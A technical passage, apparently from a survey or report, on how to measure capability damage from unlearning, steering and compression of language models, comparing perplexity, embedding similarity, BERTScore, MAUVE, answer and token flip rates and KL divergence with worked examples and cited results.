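| Drawn from the 10 most frequent | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Drawn from the 50 most frequent | 11.6 | 19.9 |
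| Drawn from the 100 most frequent | 18.2 | 27.4 |
| Real paragraphs | 25.6 | 25.6 |

The word salad made from ten phrases scores far better than real prose. GPT-2 gives low probability to the start of a new phrase, but after "in the middle" the word "of" is nearly certain, and these predictable endings lower the perplexity. The effect weakens as the stock of phrases grows, and with a hundred three-word sequences, real prose scores better. Franca and Tong later used 5,000 five-token phrases from a web corpus and got a perplexity of 60.7, against 17.1 for real text. So the failure is worst for text that recycles a handful of phrases, which a badly damaged model may produce.

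Repetition had a similar effect. He and colleagues added copies of the last four tokens to the end of each paragraph. Perplexity fell from 21.8 with no copies to 15.5 with ten, 10.7 with twenty and 8.1 with thirty, because each repeat makes the next one more predictable. Cutting off the end of a paragraph raised perplexity only slightly, although this removes information and leaves the text unfinished.

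They also found that a model can give lower perplexity to text from its own fine-tuned version than to text from a larger one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 in three sizes, had each version write text, and scored the text with the unmodified models. GPT-2-medium gave text from its own fine-tuned version a perplexity of 17.5 and text from the larger version 19.1. OPT-2.7B, a separate model from Meta, reversed the order, with 17.2 for the larger version and 19.1 for the medium one. GPT-2-small also gave the lowest perplexity to text from its own version. This is a good reason not to use the original model as the reference model when checking for capability damage. It would probably give its own output lower perplexity, so a harmless change of style could look like damage.

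### Larger scoring models

GPT-2-large is weak by today's standards, so a larger reference model might fix these problems. Most of the recent evidence comes from research on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and which researchers usually compare by output perplexity. The results should carry over to text from a steered or unlearned model, because the reference model receives only the finished text.

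Franca and Tong first showed that perplexity still has its old weakness when GPT-2-large, the standard scorer, computes it. They built four text generators that involve no training. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over, so its output is always the same. GPT-2-large gave this text a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 35.3 for text from an ordinary language model trained on the same web text. With shorter or longer lists, some versions scored between 4.7 and 7.1, well below the 17.1 for real text.

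The usual safeguard is to also report unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads over its different tokens. This catches a model that repeats one word, but the list of 400 tokens passes because its entropy is 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real text. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) adds that even minor differences in this entropy can change which model scores better on perplexity.

Using a much larger model to compute perplexity did not solve the problem in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026). The paper compared two text generators, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, under eight settings, with 40 outputs from each per setting. Perplexity scores from GPT-2-Large and Qwen3-8B-Base, which is roughly ten times larger, agreed almost perfectly. DiDi-Instruct had lower perplexity under both models in all eight settings, by factors of 1.5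 to 4.7. But a model judge rated MDLM's text higher in seven settings and rated the two equal in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct seems to get lower perplexity because it often repeats chunks of sensible sentences, which are easy for a model of any size to predict.

Changing the scorer can alter the size of a difference and sometimes the ranking. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) rescored its outputs with two Qwen2.5 models, and one lead of about 5% under GPT-2-large shrank to 3%, while some other rankings changed. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how natural the secret prompts were in several methods for marking ownership of a model. Two sets of prompts had perplexities of 245 and 168 under GPT-2, and 1,048 and 86 under Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The order is the same, but the ratio grew from about 1.5 to 12. A difference of a few percent in output perplexity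 is therefore weak evidence about capability, and it makes sense to check that it holds under a second reference model.

A larger reference model should detect more factual errors, but if it has learned less about the subject than the original model had, it will also lack some of the knowledge that the original model lost.

### PreUnlearn: perplexity against accuracy

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested fixed-text perplexity on real cases of unlearning. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic, 100 sets in all. They then unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

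For each modified model they computed a perplexity ratio, which is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before:

$$R = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{modified}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{original}}}$$

They measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. A rise on the forgotten passages is intended, but a rise on the others suggests capability damage.

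The average ratio fell with distance for all six combinations of model and method, but its size depended heavily on the method. On the forgotten passages, the ratio reached 12.85 for gradient ascent with Qwen but stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL on both models. Gradient ascent also left a long tail of passages with rises far above the average. Under the same settings, forgetting some topics spread more damage than forgetting others.

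To see whether these ratios meant lost knowledge, Su and colleagues generated multiple-choice questions from the passages and had the models answer without seeing the text. They did this for Llama after gradient ascent:

| Questions about | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| Other passages, same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
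| Passages on other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

The two measures agree on the order, which is encouraging, but most of the agreement comes from the large drop for the forgotten passages. By the formulas for paired tests, distinguishing a 3.6-point drop from a 2.9-point drop would take about 32,000 questions at each distance if 10% of answers flip.

The size of a perplexity increase doesn't predict the size of the accuracy drop. The perplexity ratio for the same topic is 1.5 times the ratio for other topics, and accuracy drops by an extra 0.7 points. The ratio for the forgotten passages is 1.4 times the ratio for the same topic, but the extra drop is 5.7 points. On unrelated topics, a ratio of 2.31 means that the typical token has less than half its old probability, yet accuracy fell by under three points. One likely reason is that multiple-choice scoring, like a temperature of zero, hides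 such shifts as long as the right option remains the most probable. The same model might do much worse if it had to write the answer out.

Su and colleagues say that this accuracy check covers one model and one method. That method is also the harshest, so a developer who sees a ratio of 1.1 with NPO or UNDIAL can't judge from the table whether to worry. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that perplexity can rise without much loss of performance, and that it can stay level while answers or refusals change.

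In the other half of their work, they try to forecast the damage before any unlearning. They divide the logarithm of the ratio on some evaluation text by the logarithm of the ratio on the forgotten passages. A 0 means no spillover, and a 1 means that the evaluation text was damaged as much as the target. The averages in the table are about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics. They then train simple statistical models to predict this number from features of the texts, such as their length and how similar the two sets are in subject. Similarity in subject was the strongest predictor. It's hard to say how accurate the forecasts are. For UNDIAL on Llama, one analysis gives a rank correlation of at least 0.86 between predicted and measured damage, and another gives 0.59. The forecasts also predict perplexity, so their relation to lost ability is just as unclear. They are probably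 most useful for deciding which forget sets to test first.

### Where perplexity is useful

Perplexity is good at catching collapse. When gradient ascent multiplies it by 12.85, something has clearly gone badly wrong, and the check takes little enough compute to run every few updates. The warning signs are a large rise on fixed text and a large fall on the model's own outputs. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection*, GPT-2's perplexity is 25.4 on real web text, far lower on highly repetitive text, and far higher on near-random text.

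Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, found a milder case of low perplexity. Paneru fine-tuned Mistral-7B to make AI-written prose sound human, and its output had a perplexity of 9.03 under GPT-2, against 23.69 for human writing. The output also had a much more repetitive vocabulary, and its passages were about 50% longer than the human ones. Paneru did not ask readers which they preferred, so the low perplexity shows that the text was unusual but not necessarily bad.

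Evaluators should compare output perplexity with that of the original model's replies to the same prompts, and check for both increases and decreases. They can also count repeated phrases with almost no extra effort. In tests by He and colleagues, 2% of four-token sequences were repeated in real paragraphs, compared with 54% in word salad made from ten phrases.

Perplexity on the same fixed text is also useful for ranking checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved it every 100 updates. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower perplexity closely tracked higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. But on strings of 128 bits, eight times longer than any in training, the correlation became positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one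 of the worst perplexities.

A developer deciding when to stop NPO could therefore use perplexity on ordinary harmless text to discard the clearly worse checkpoints, then run benchmarks only on the few that remain. The perplexity ranking is much less reliable on long documents, rare languages or other text far from the model's training data.

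## What embedding similarity measures and what it misses

Embedding similarity compares what the original and modified models write in answer to the same prompt, which neither kind of perplexity does. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. If the modified model's vectors are close to the original's, researchers usually conclude that the intervention changed little.

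Embedding similarity measures how much an answer has changed from the original, not whether it has become worse. The score can be low for a better answer that is worded differently, and high for one that a single changed word has made wrong.

### Cosine similarity

The simplest version gives each whole answer one vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

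Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here the vectors represent answers, though researchers also use the formula to compare steering vectors. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use it to compare answers from before and after unlearning, with the embedding model Sentence-BERT and negative values replaced by zero.

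Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens, so changing one token has little effect. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. If one token changes, the other 19 still match, and the cosine is 19/20, or 0.95. Inserting a "not" gives 20/√(20 × 21), or 0.98. Real token vectors overlap and depend on context, but measured values can be similar. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding, which gave a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

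Yuan and colleagues give an example in which an unlearned model, asked how many novels one of TOFU's invented authors had published, answers five instead of nine and then adds a list of titles. They use it to show that cosine similarity falls when a model adds made-up material. Without the list, the answer would have been wrong by a single word, and the cosine similarity would probably have stayed high despite the error.

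### Negation and numbers in newer embedding models

Embedding models have improved a lot since Sentence-BERT appeared in 2019, but these weaknesses remain. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine newer models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it and its negation. Eight models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both a similarity score of 0.95. This headline is a hard case, and across all the pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time.

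Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system designed to flag a rewritten instruction as having drifted from the original if their cosine similarity was below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the harmful changes scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99. The hardest changes to detect were altered quantities and "must" weakened to "should".

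Frias traces this to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. When Frias compared pairs that had the same number of words in common, the two best embedding models scored the faithful version higher in roughly 79% to 90% of comparisons. So the vectors contain information about meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The percentages are rough because the test sets had only ten pairs of each type.

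Embedding models seem to do worse with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on matching questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with one of two answers that differed only in a figure, here 20% or 5%. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than detecting a changed figure, because the model has to work out which figure meets the condition.

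Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether similarity between measurements falls as the quantities move apart, which is closer to what a damage check needs. The 24 models they tested ordered 68% of pairs correctly on average, and the best managed 75%. Two of the most widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look more alike as text. Larger models weren't clearly better. The three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding all scored between 69% and 70%. A researcher therefore can't assume that an answer with a small numerical error will score higher than one with a large error.

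Cao tries to make embeddings more sensitive to negation by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to it, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models further on negated and hedged sentences. Yuan and colleagues instead check answers for factual correctness with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. But the entailment model that Frias tried did well on one set of instructions and was close to chance on a second set written separately, so an entailment model needs to be tested on the answers it will judge.

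### A different answer may be a better one

Similarity falls when the modified model corrects a wrong answer from the original model, so a perfect score would require it to repeat every mistake the original made. Similarity also falls when the modified model is briefer or adds a sensible warning.

An early safety study shows how far similarity and quality can diverge. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to stop models answering harmful questions, and in one variant also trained them to give unrelated answers to those questions. They then put 200 ordinary questions to the models. A similarity metric called BLEURT, which is a trained language model and not a cosine, compared the answers with the original model's, and a reward model scored their quality. Higher is better in both columns for Llama 2 7B:

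| Model | Similarity to original | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sampled again | −0.421 | −3.338 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.689 | −4.252 |
| After gradient ascent with unrelated answers | −1.319 | −3.438 |

Similarity scores suggest that the variant with unrelated answers did far more damage than plain gradient ascent. But the reward model scored that variant nearly the same as the original model, and plain gradient ascent well below it. For two smaller models, the reward even rose after unlearning with this variant while similarity fell, which Yao and colleagues attribute to random sampling. Reward models make mistakes too, so we can't tell from the table which method did less damage, but it does show that a developer who used similarity alone could have picked the wrong one.

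When embedding similarity is included in a composite score presented as a measure of ability, a change of style can lower that score even if ability is unchanged. Yuan and colleagues combine cosine similarity with five other metrics into a score called Model Utility. They use the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values. If all six metrics are 0.9 and a harmless change of style lowers the cosine similarity to 0.6, Model Utility falls from 0.90 to 0.83.

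### Finding the noise floor

The first row of the table compares two sets of answers from the same unmodified model. The score isn't perfect because a model that samples its answers rarely writes the same thing twice. This score is the noise floor, and other scores can be interpreted only by comparison with it. For example, Llama 2 scored −0.689 after gradient ascent, which is higher than the −0.778 that the smaller OPT-1.3B scored against itself without any unlearning.

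To find the floor, a researcher can reuse Kaplan's design, with answers A and B from the original model and C from the modified model:

1. For each prompt, compute the similarity of A to B, then the average of A to C and B to C.
2. Subtract the second number from the first. The mean over all prompts is the change beyond ordinary variation.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of prompts to get a standard error.

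Suppose the floor is 0.86, the modified model scores 0.84, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 over 400 prompts. The standard error is 0.0075, so the drop of 0.02 is almost certainly a real change, but not necessarily a loss of capability.

The method fails at temperature zero because the original model gives almost identical answers both times. The similarity floor is then close to 1, so any harmless rewording looks like an effect of the intervention. Yao and colleagues sampled three answers per prompt from each model, but kept only the most similar of the nine possible pairs. This is lenient, since a model can still score well if one answer is similar to the original model's and the other two are bad.

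A modified model can also score above the floor by giving less varied answers. If each answer's vector has length 1 and the average of the original model's vectors for a prompt has length m, two independent answers from the original model have an expected cosine of m², which is the floor. A model that always gave the same answer, with a vector pointing in the average direction, would score m. With a floor of 0.81, it would score 0.90. A score above the floor is a reason to check whether the modified model is giving similar answers each time.

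### BERTScore and missing endings

BERTScore compares answers token by token. It gives every token a vector that depends on its context, then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other answer. For tokens c in the modified model's answer C and o in the original's answer O,

$$P = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{o \in O} \cos(c, o) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \max_{c \in C} \cos(c, o) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

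Precision (P) falls when the new answer adds material that the old one lacked, recall (R) falls when it leaves out material from the old one, and F combines the two.

F can fall only a little when text is missing. Suppose a twelve-token answer loses its last six tokens, which contained a safety warning, and the rest stays the same. Precision is 1. If the best match for each missing token has a similarity of 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F is 0.86.

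He and colleagues found a stronger version of this when they cut the ends off human-written news summaries and compared them with ten other people's summaries of the same articles. Precision rose as they cut more, cancelling the drop in recall, so F did not fall as it should have. They suspect that different summaries agree most in their opening parts. BERTScore did detect the cuts in translations, where the two versions were nearly identical before the cuts. Open-ended answers vary more, as summaries do, so it makes sense to report recall separately. Recall alone, however, can fail to penalize excess text. It rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when He and colleagues submitted the whole article in place of a summary.

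Safety researchers have used BERTScore to evaluate both unlearning and steering. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) used it to judge the quality of a steered model's text. Yao and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was at least 10% more similar to a known wrong answer than to the right one. This rule probably misses subtle errors, because if the right and wrong answers differ by one digit, an answer similar to one will also be similar to the other.

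Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, apply a similar idea to reasoning models. They warn that the cosine similarity between two whole chains of reasoning can stay high when the model repeats familiar phrases but no longer gives the core of the argument. So they match each step of the correct reasoning with the most similar step the model wrote, and average the results. This average handles reordered steps much better but, like recall, doesn't penalise a false step added to an otherwise correct chain.

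### MAUVE and the choice of features

MAUVE compares two sets of texts, for example 1,000 answers from each model, without pairing them:

1. A language model, by default GPT-2, reads each text, and MAUVE keeps the vector at the final token. These vectors are the features.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the vectors into groups. He and colleagues used one group for every ten generated texts.
3. The share of each set that falls into each group gives two histograms, P and Q.
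4. MAUVE mixes the histograms in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and for each mixture plots the point

$$\left(e^{-5\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)},\; e^{-5\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)}\right)$$

The MAUVE score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 for identical histograms and about 0.004 for sets with no group in common. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) also offers the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets of vectors without grouping them.

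MAUVE does not account for which answer belongs to which prompt, so a model whose answers were all correct but shuffled among the prompts would get a perfect score.

He and colleagues tested MAUVE on 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, with 1,000 others for comparison. They replaced ten consecutive tokens in each paragraph, about 4% of the text, with random ones, and computed the features with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions:

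| Random tokens at | GPT-2 features | RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| The start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| The middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| The end | 0.005 | 0.036 |

Ten tokens of gibberish in the middle of the text lower the MAUVE score by 6.5% with GPT-2 features and 89.7% with RoBERTa features. GPT-2 attends mostly to recent tokens, so the vector at the end of a paragraph contains little about its middle. The 6.5% drop is also less than twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, so a single run could miss it. The same ten tokens at the end of the text bring the score almost to its minimum, so MAUVE doesn't measure how much damage there is.

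RoBERTa features are better for detecting gibberish, but they also failed a test in which He and colleagues swapped sentences, which ruins the order of an argument. Features from a third model, ELECTRA, passed, though they were very sensitive to trivial faults such as missing articles.

The top row gives the noise floor for human writing, where real paragraphs score 0.96 rather than 1 against other real paragraphs. For capability damage, the equivalent noise floor is the score between two sets of the original model's answers. All the sets should be the same size, because the score also depends on the number of texts in them.

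### Screening answers in bulk

These metrics are most useful for finding large changes among thousands of answers. Cao found that for every embedding model tested, cosine similarity generally rose with human ratings of sentence similarity. Those ratings depended largely on topic, so cosine similarity should be good at detecting answers that have drifted off topic. Agreement with human ratings varies by task. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.54 with ratings of preserved content when models changed the sentiment of English sentences, and 0.28 when they removed toxic language.

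The scale needs calibrating for each embedding model. In Cao's data, sentence pairs that people considered almost unrelated still scored between 0.6 and 1 with E5 models. An easy way to find the bottom of the scale is to measure the similarity between the original model's answers to different prompts. If those average 0.70 and the noise floor is 0.86, a score of 0.72 probably means the topic has changed, even though 0.72 sounds fairly high.

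A small group of ruined answers can leave the average similarity almost unchanged. Suppose 30 answers out of 1,000 become refusals and their cosine similarity falls from 0.85 to 0.20. The mean drops by only 0.02, about as much as a slight change of style might cause. Sorting the answers by score puts most of those 30 near the bottom, where someone can read them in a few minutes. Gibberish and empty answers should also appear there.

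Blanket refusals also resemble each other. If the modified model's answers to unrelated prompts are much more similar to one another than the original model's were, the modified model has probably started giving a stock reply. A refusal that repeats the question is harder to catch, because "I can't help you kill a Python process" shares its subject and several words with a useful answer. Comparing every answer with a few typical refusals and with the original model's answer should catch more of these.

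## Counting changed tokens and changed answers

Cosine similarity compares two finished answers, which may differ only because of random sampling. A researcher can avoid that noise by giving both models the same text and comparing their predictions at every token. This takes one pass through each model, so it needs little more compute than fixed-text perplexity. On a benchmark, the researcher can similarly compare the two models' answers question by question.

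### Comparing predictions at one token

A token flip occurs when the modified model's top-ranked next token differs from the original model's. For example, suppose only two tokens can come next. If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the modified model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the top-ranked token has changed. The token flip rate is the share of positions in a text where this happens.

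Total variation measures how much probability has moved. If p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and q(v) is the modified model's,

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Here it is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the probability has moved from the first token to the second. KL divergence compares the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

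This gives 0.6 × 0.288 − 0.4 × 0.318, or about 0.045 nats. For a whole text, researchers average each statistic over all positions.

Perplexity can improve even when the top-ranked token changes. With the same numbers, the modified model's loss is 0.288 nats higher than the original's if the text continues with the first token, and 0.318 nats lower if it continues with the second. In a text with one position of each kind, average loss falls by 0.015 nats, so perplexity improves slightly although the top-ranked token changed at both positions. KL divergence weights the two outcomes by the original model's probabilities. It is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel.

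### Gains that hide losses

Accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After an intervention, it gets 60 of those wrong and another 60 that it used to get wrong right. Accuracy is still 60%, but 12% of the answers have changed between right and wrong, and the model now fails a tenth of the questions it used to answer correctly. Adding more questions wouldn't make accuracy reveal this, because the true difference in accuracy is zero. The paired tests described earlier use the same counts, but only to test whether losses outnumber gains.

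If a paper reports both the drop in accuracy D and the answer flip rate F, a reader can recover the losses and gains:

$$\text{lost} = \frac{F + D}{2} \qquad \text{gained} = \frac{F - D}{2}$$

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also divides the losses by the number of answers that were right to begin with, which gives 10% in the example above. That number is probably more useful to someone who relied on those answers.

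The argument for counting flips comes from research on compression. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy usually changed by less than a point, but several percent of answers typically flipped. In one case, Cohere's Command R+ solved 69.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems both before and after 8-bit compression, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped. On a test of 1,319 problems, that is 82 correct answers lost and 82 gained.

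They also tested whether models with more flips write worse answers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the replies out of ten. The results for Llama 2 70B were:

| Version | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | MMLU answers flipped | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | – | 7.43 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26% | 7.23 |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32% | 7.06 |
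| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.73% | 7.00 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.05% | 6.94 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.45 | 4.26% | 6.80 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% | 7.02 |

The MT-Bench score falls steadily as flips increase, except in the last row. But the first compressed version gave almost the same MMLU answers as the original and still lost 0.2 points on MT-Bench, so much of the variation in that column could be noise. For Llama 2 13B, the version with the most flips scored higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise could explain some of the drops.

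They therefore read the 70B model's replies themselves and found similar problems in about 30 of them. Both compressed versions they read listed pi as a variable when asked to extract the variables from some equations. The 4-bit version also ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective and may not be representative, and they describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

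One of their demonstrations seems to overstate the case against perplexity. They added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B, and perplexity stayed at 5.70 while KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67. Perplexity can only stay fixed if the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1. If they were rescaled to add up to 1, average surprise would rise by about as much as KL divergence, so even the mildest noise, with a KL of 0.20, would raise perplexity to about 7.0. Their evidence from real compressed models is better. The log-probabilities of individual tokens in Wikipedia text moved up about as often as down, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

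### Why losses and gains nearly balance

Random damage can fix about as many answers as it breaks, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and a good model has more right answers to lose. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, which is the difference in probability between a model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small changes overturn narrow margins more easily, so 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance.

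Unlearning may well be an exception to this pattern. It targets knowledge the model has, so the affected answers often have wide margins, and answers that rely on any adjacent knowledge it damages may too. Losses should then outnumber gains on those questions, and accuracy on a test of that subject would show the damage. Counting flips is most useful for diffuse changes, whose gains and losses mostly cancel out in accuracy.

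An answer flip rate also needs a noise floor, like the 1.3% that Kübler and colleagues found. The floor is probably higher on GSM8K, where one changed token early in a solution can alter everything after it. Without a second run of the original Command R+, it is hard to say how much of the 12.4% came from compression.

### From divergence to token flips

Papers often report KL divergence without a flip rate, so readers need to know how a given divergence relates to changes in a model's decisions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this relationship on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text, from five collections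 covering mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia.

The fraction of top-ranked tokens that changed was nearly equal to the total variation. The median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 would mean that about 4% of top-ranked tokens had changed.

For KL divergence, the relationship is a square root, so four times the KL divergence means about twice as many flips. Suppose the modified model's log-odds in the two-token example shifted only half as far from the original's. The probabilities would be about 0.526 and 0.474. Total variation would fall from 0.15 to 0.074, roughly half, while KL divergence would fall from 0.045 to 0.011, roughly a quarter. Fisher information, which some measures of unlearning use, describes this quadratic growth for small changes to the weights. A token flips only if the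 shift is larger than the gap between the top two tokens. If small gaps are spread evenly, half the shift flips half as many tokens, so flips grow in proportion to the shift while KL divergence grows with its square.

The square-root relationship held well up to about 0.25 nats, but the number of flips for a given KL varied fourfold across models and texts. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the root. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average KL of 0.01. If every token in the first text has a KL of 0.01, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If four tokens in the second have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none, the average is 0.02. The second text should then have about a fifth as many flips at the same reported KL. Mathematical solutions are closer to the second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain.

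Felicio then compared pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and counted how often each statistic gave the lower value to the copy with more flips:

| Pairs compared | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence therefore works well for ranking several versions of one model on one text. It is much less reliable for comparing figures from two papers, where it puts about 11% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation. A researcher who has both models can count the flips directly without extra computation.

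Keeping only the original model's 64 most probable tokens and grouping the rest together typically lowered both statistics by well under 1%. When the models computed their outputs in 16-bit numbers, the top two tokens tied exactly at about 1% of positions, where any tiny change can cause a flip. Computing the last layer in 32-bit numbers avoids these ties.

The one-for-one conversion also held up fairly well in tests whose criteria Felicio set in advance. On a new collection of Python code, the typical ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, while three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. On three other models, the ratio stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 copies made with standard compression software or released by a developer, though the typical ratio across all of one model's copies fell to 0.91 on code.

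### Changed decisions and worse decisions

Many token flips only swap one good wording for another, but a single flip in a calculation can make the answer wrong. Felicio deleted weights from Gemma 3 4B by two methods that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K text (0.10 nats) and nearly the same token flip rate, yet one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

The conversion is also not guaranteed to work for safety interventions. The only mathematical constraint is that a token can't flip unless total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. In the two-token example the gap was 0.2, so a flip needed at least 0.1. This constraint allows several times more flips than compression produces. For compression, the ratio is close to 1 because predictions move much as they would under random noise, which narrows small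 gaps about as often as it widens them.

Steering adds the same vector at every token, and safety fine-tuning rewards particular kinds of answer, so neither necessarily behaves like noise. If training moves the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, total variation is 0.3 but the top-ranked token does not flip. An intervention that consistently favours the second-ranked token could cause more flips than total variation suggests. Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns that the conversion needs to be checked for it. Adding increasing amounts of noise to the original model gives a scale for comparison, but only for damage that resembles noise.

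A safety intervention is also supposed to change some decisions. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with fraud should have a high flip rate on those requests. A researcher measuring capability damage therefore has to use text from harmless tasks, and still has to check whether the changes there made the answers worse.

### Unlearned models

The best use of KL divergence on unlearned models comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They compared three methods for removing hazardous biology and computer security knowledge from Zephyr-7B: RMU, their own K-FADE, and ELM, which penalises KL divergence and loss of fluency during training. All three lowered scores on the hazardous questions by about the same amount. To look for side effects, they had the original model answer 30,000 ordinary instructions and measured how far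 each unlearned model's predictions on those answers had moved:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

MMLU can't distinguish RMU from K-FADE, since each score has a standard error of 0.4 points. KL divergence clearly does, with K-FADE's nearly 50% lower than RMU's, but it may favour K-FADE, whose training limits KL divergence on other harmless text. If the square-root relation between KL divergence and token flips applied here, K-FADE would flip only about a quarter fewer tokens than RMU.

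The averages don't show how the damage differs between methods. ELM changed almost every answer a little, while RMU left most answers almost unchanged and changed a few drastically. When McKinney and colleagues read the answers with the highest KL, they found that RMU and K-FADE produced gibberish on some texts about viruses or hacking. ELM had become noticeably worse at programming and responded to simple C programs with non sequiturs. Neither MMLU nor the average KL would have revealed that loss. The researchers used KL to choose which answers to read, and this is probably its most valuable use for someone checking an unlearned model.

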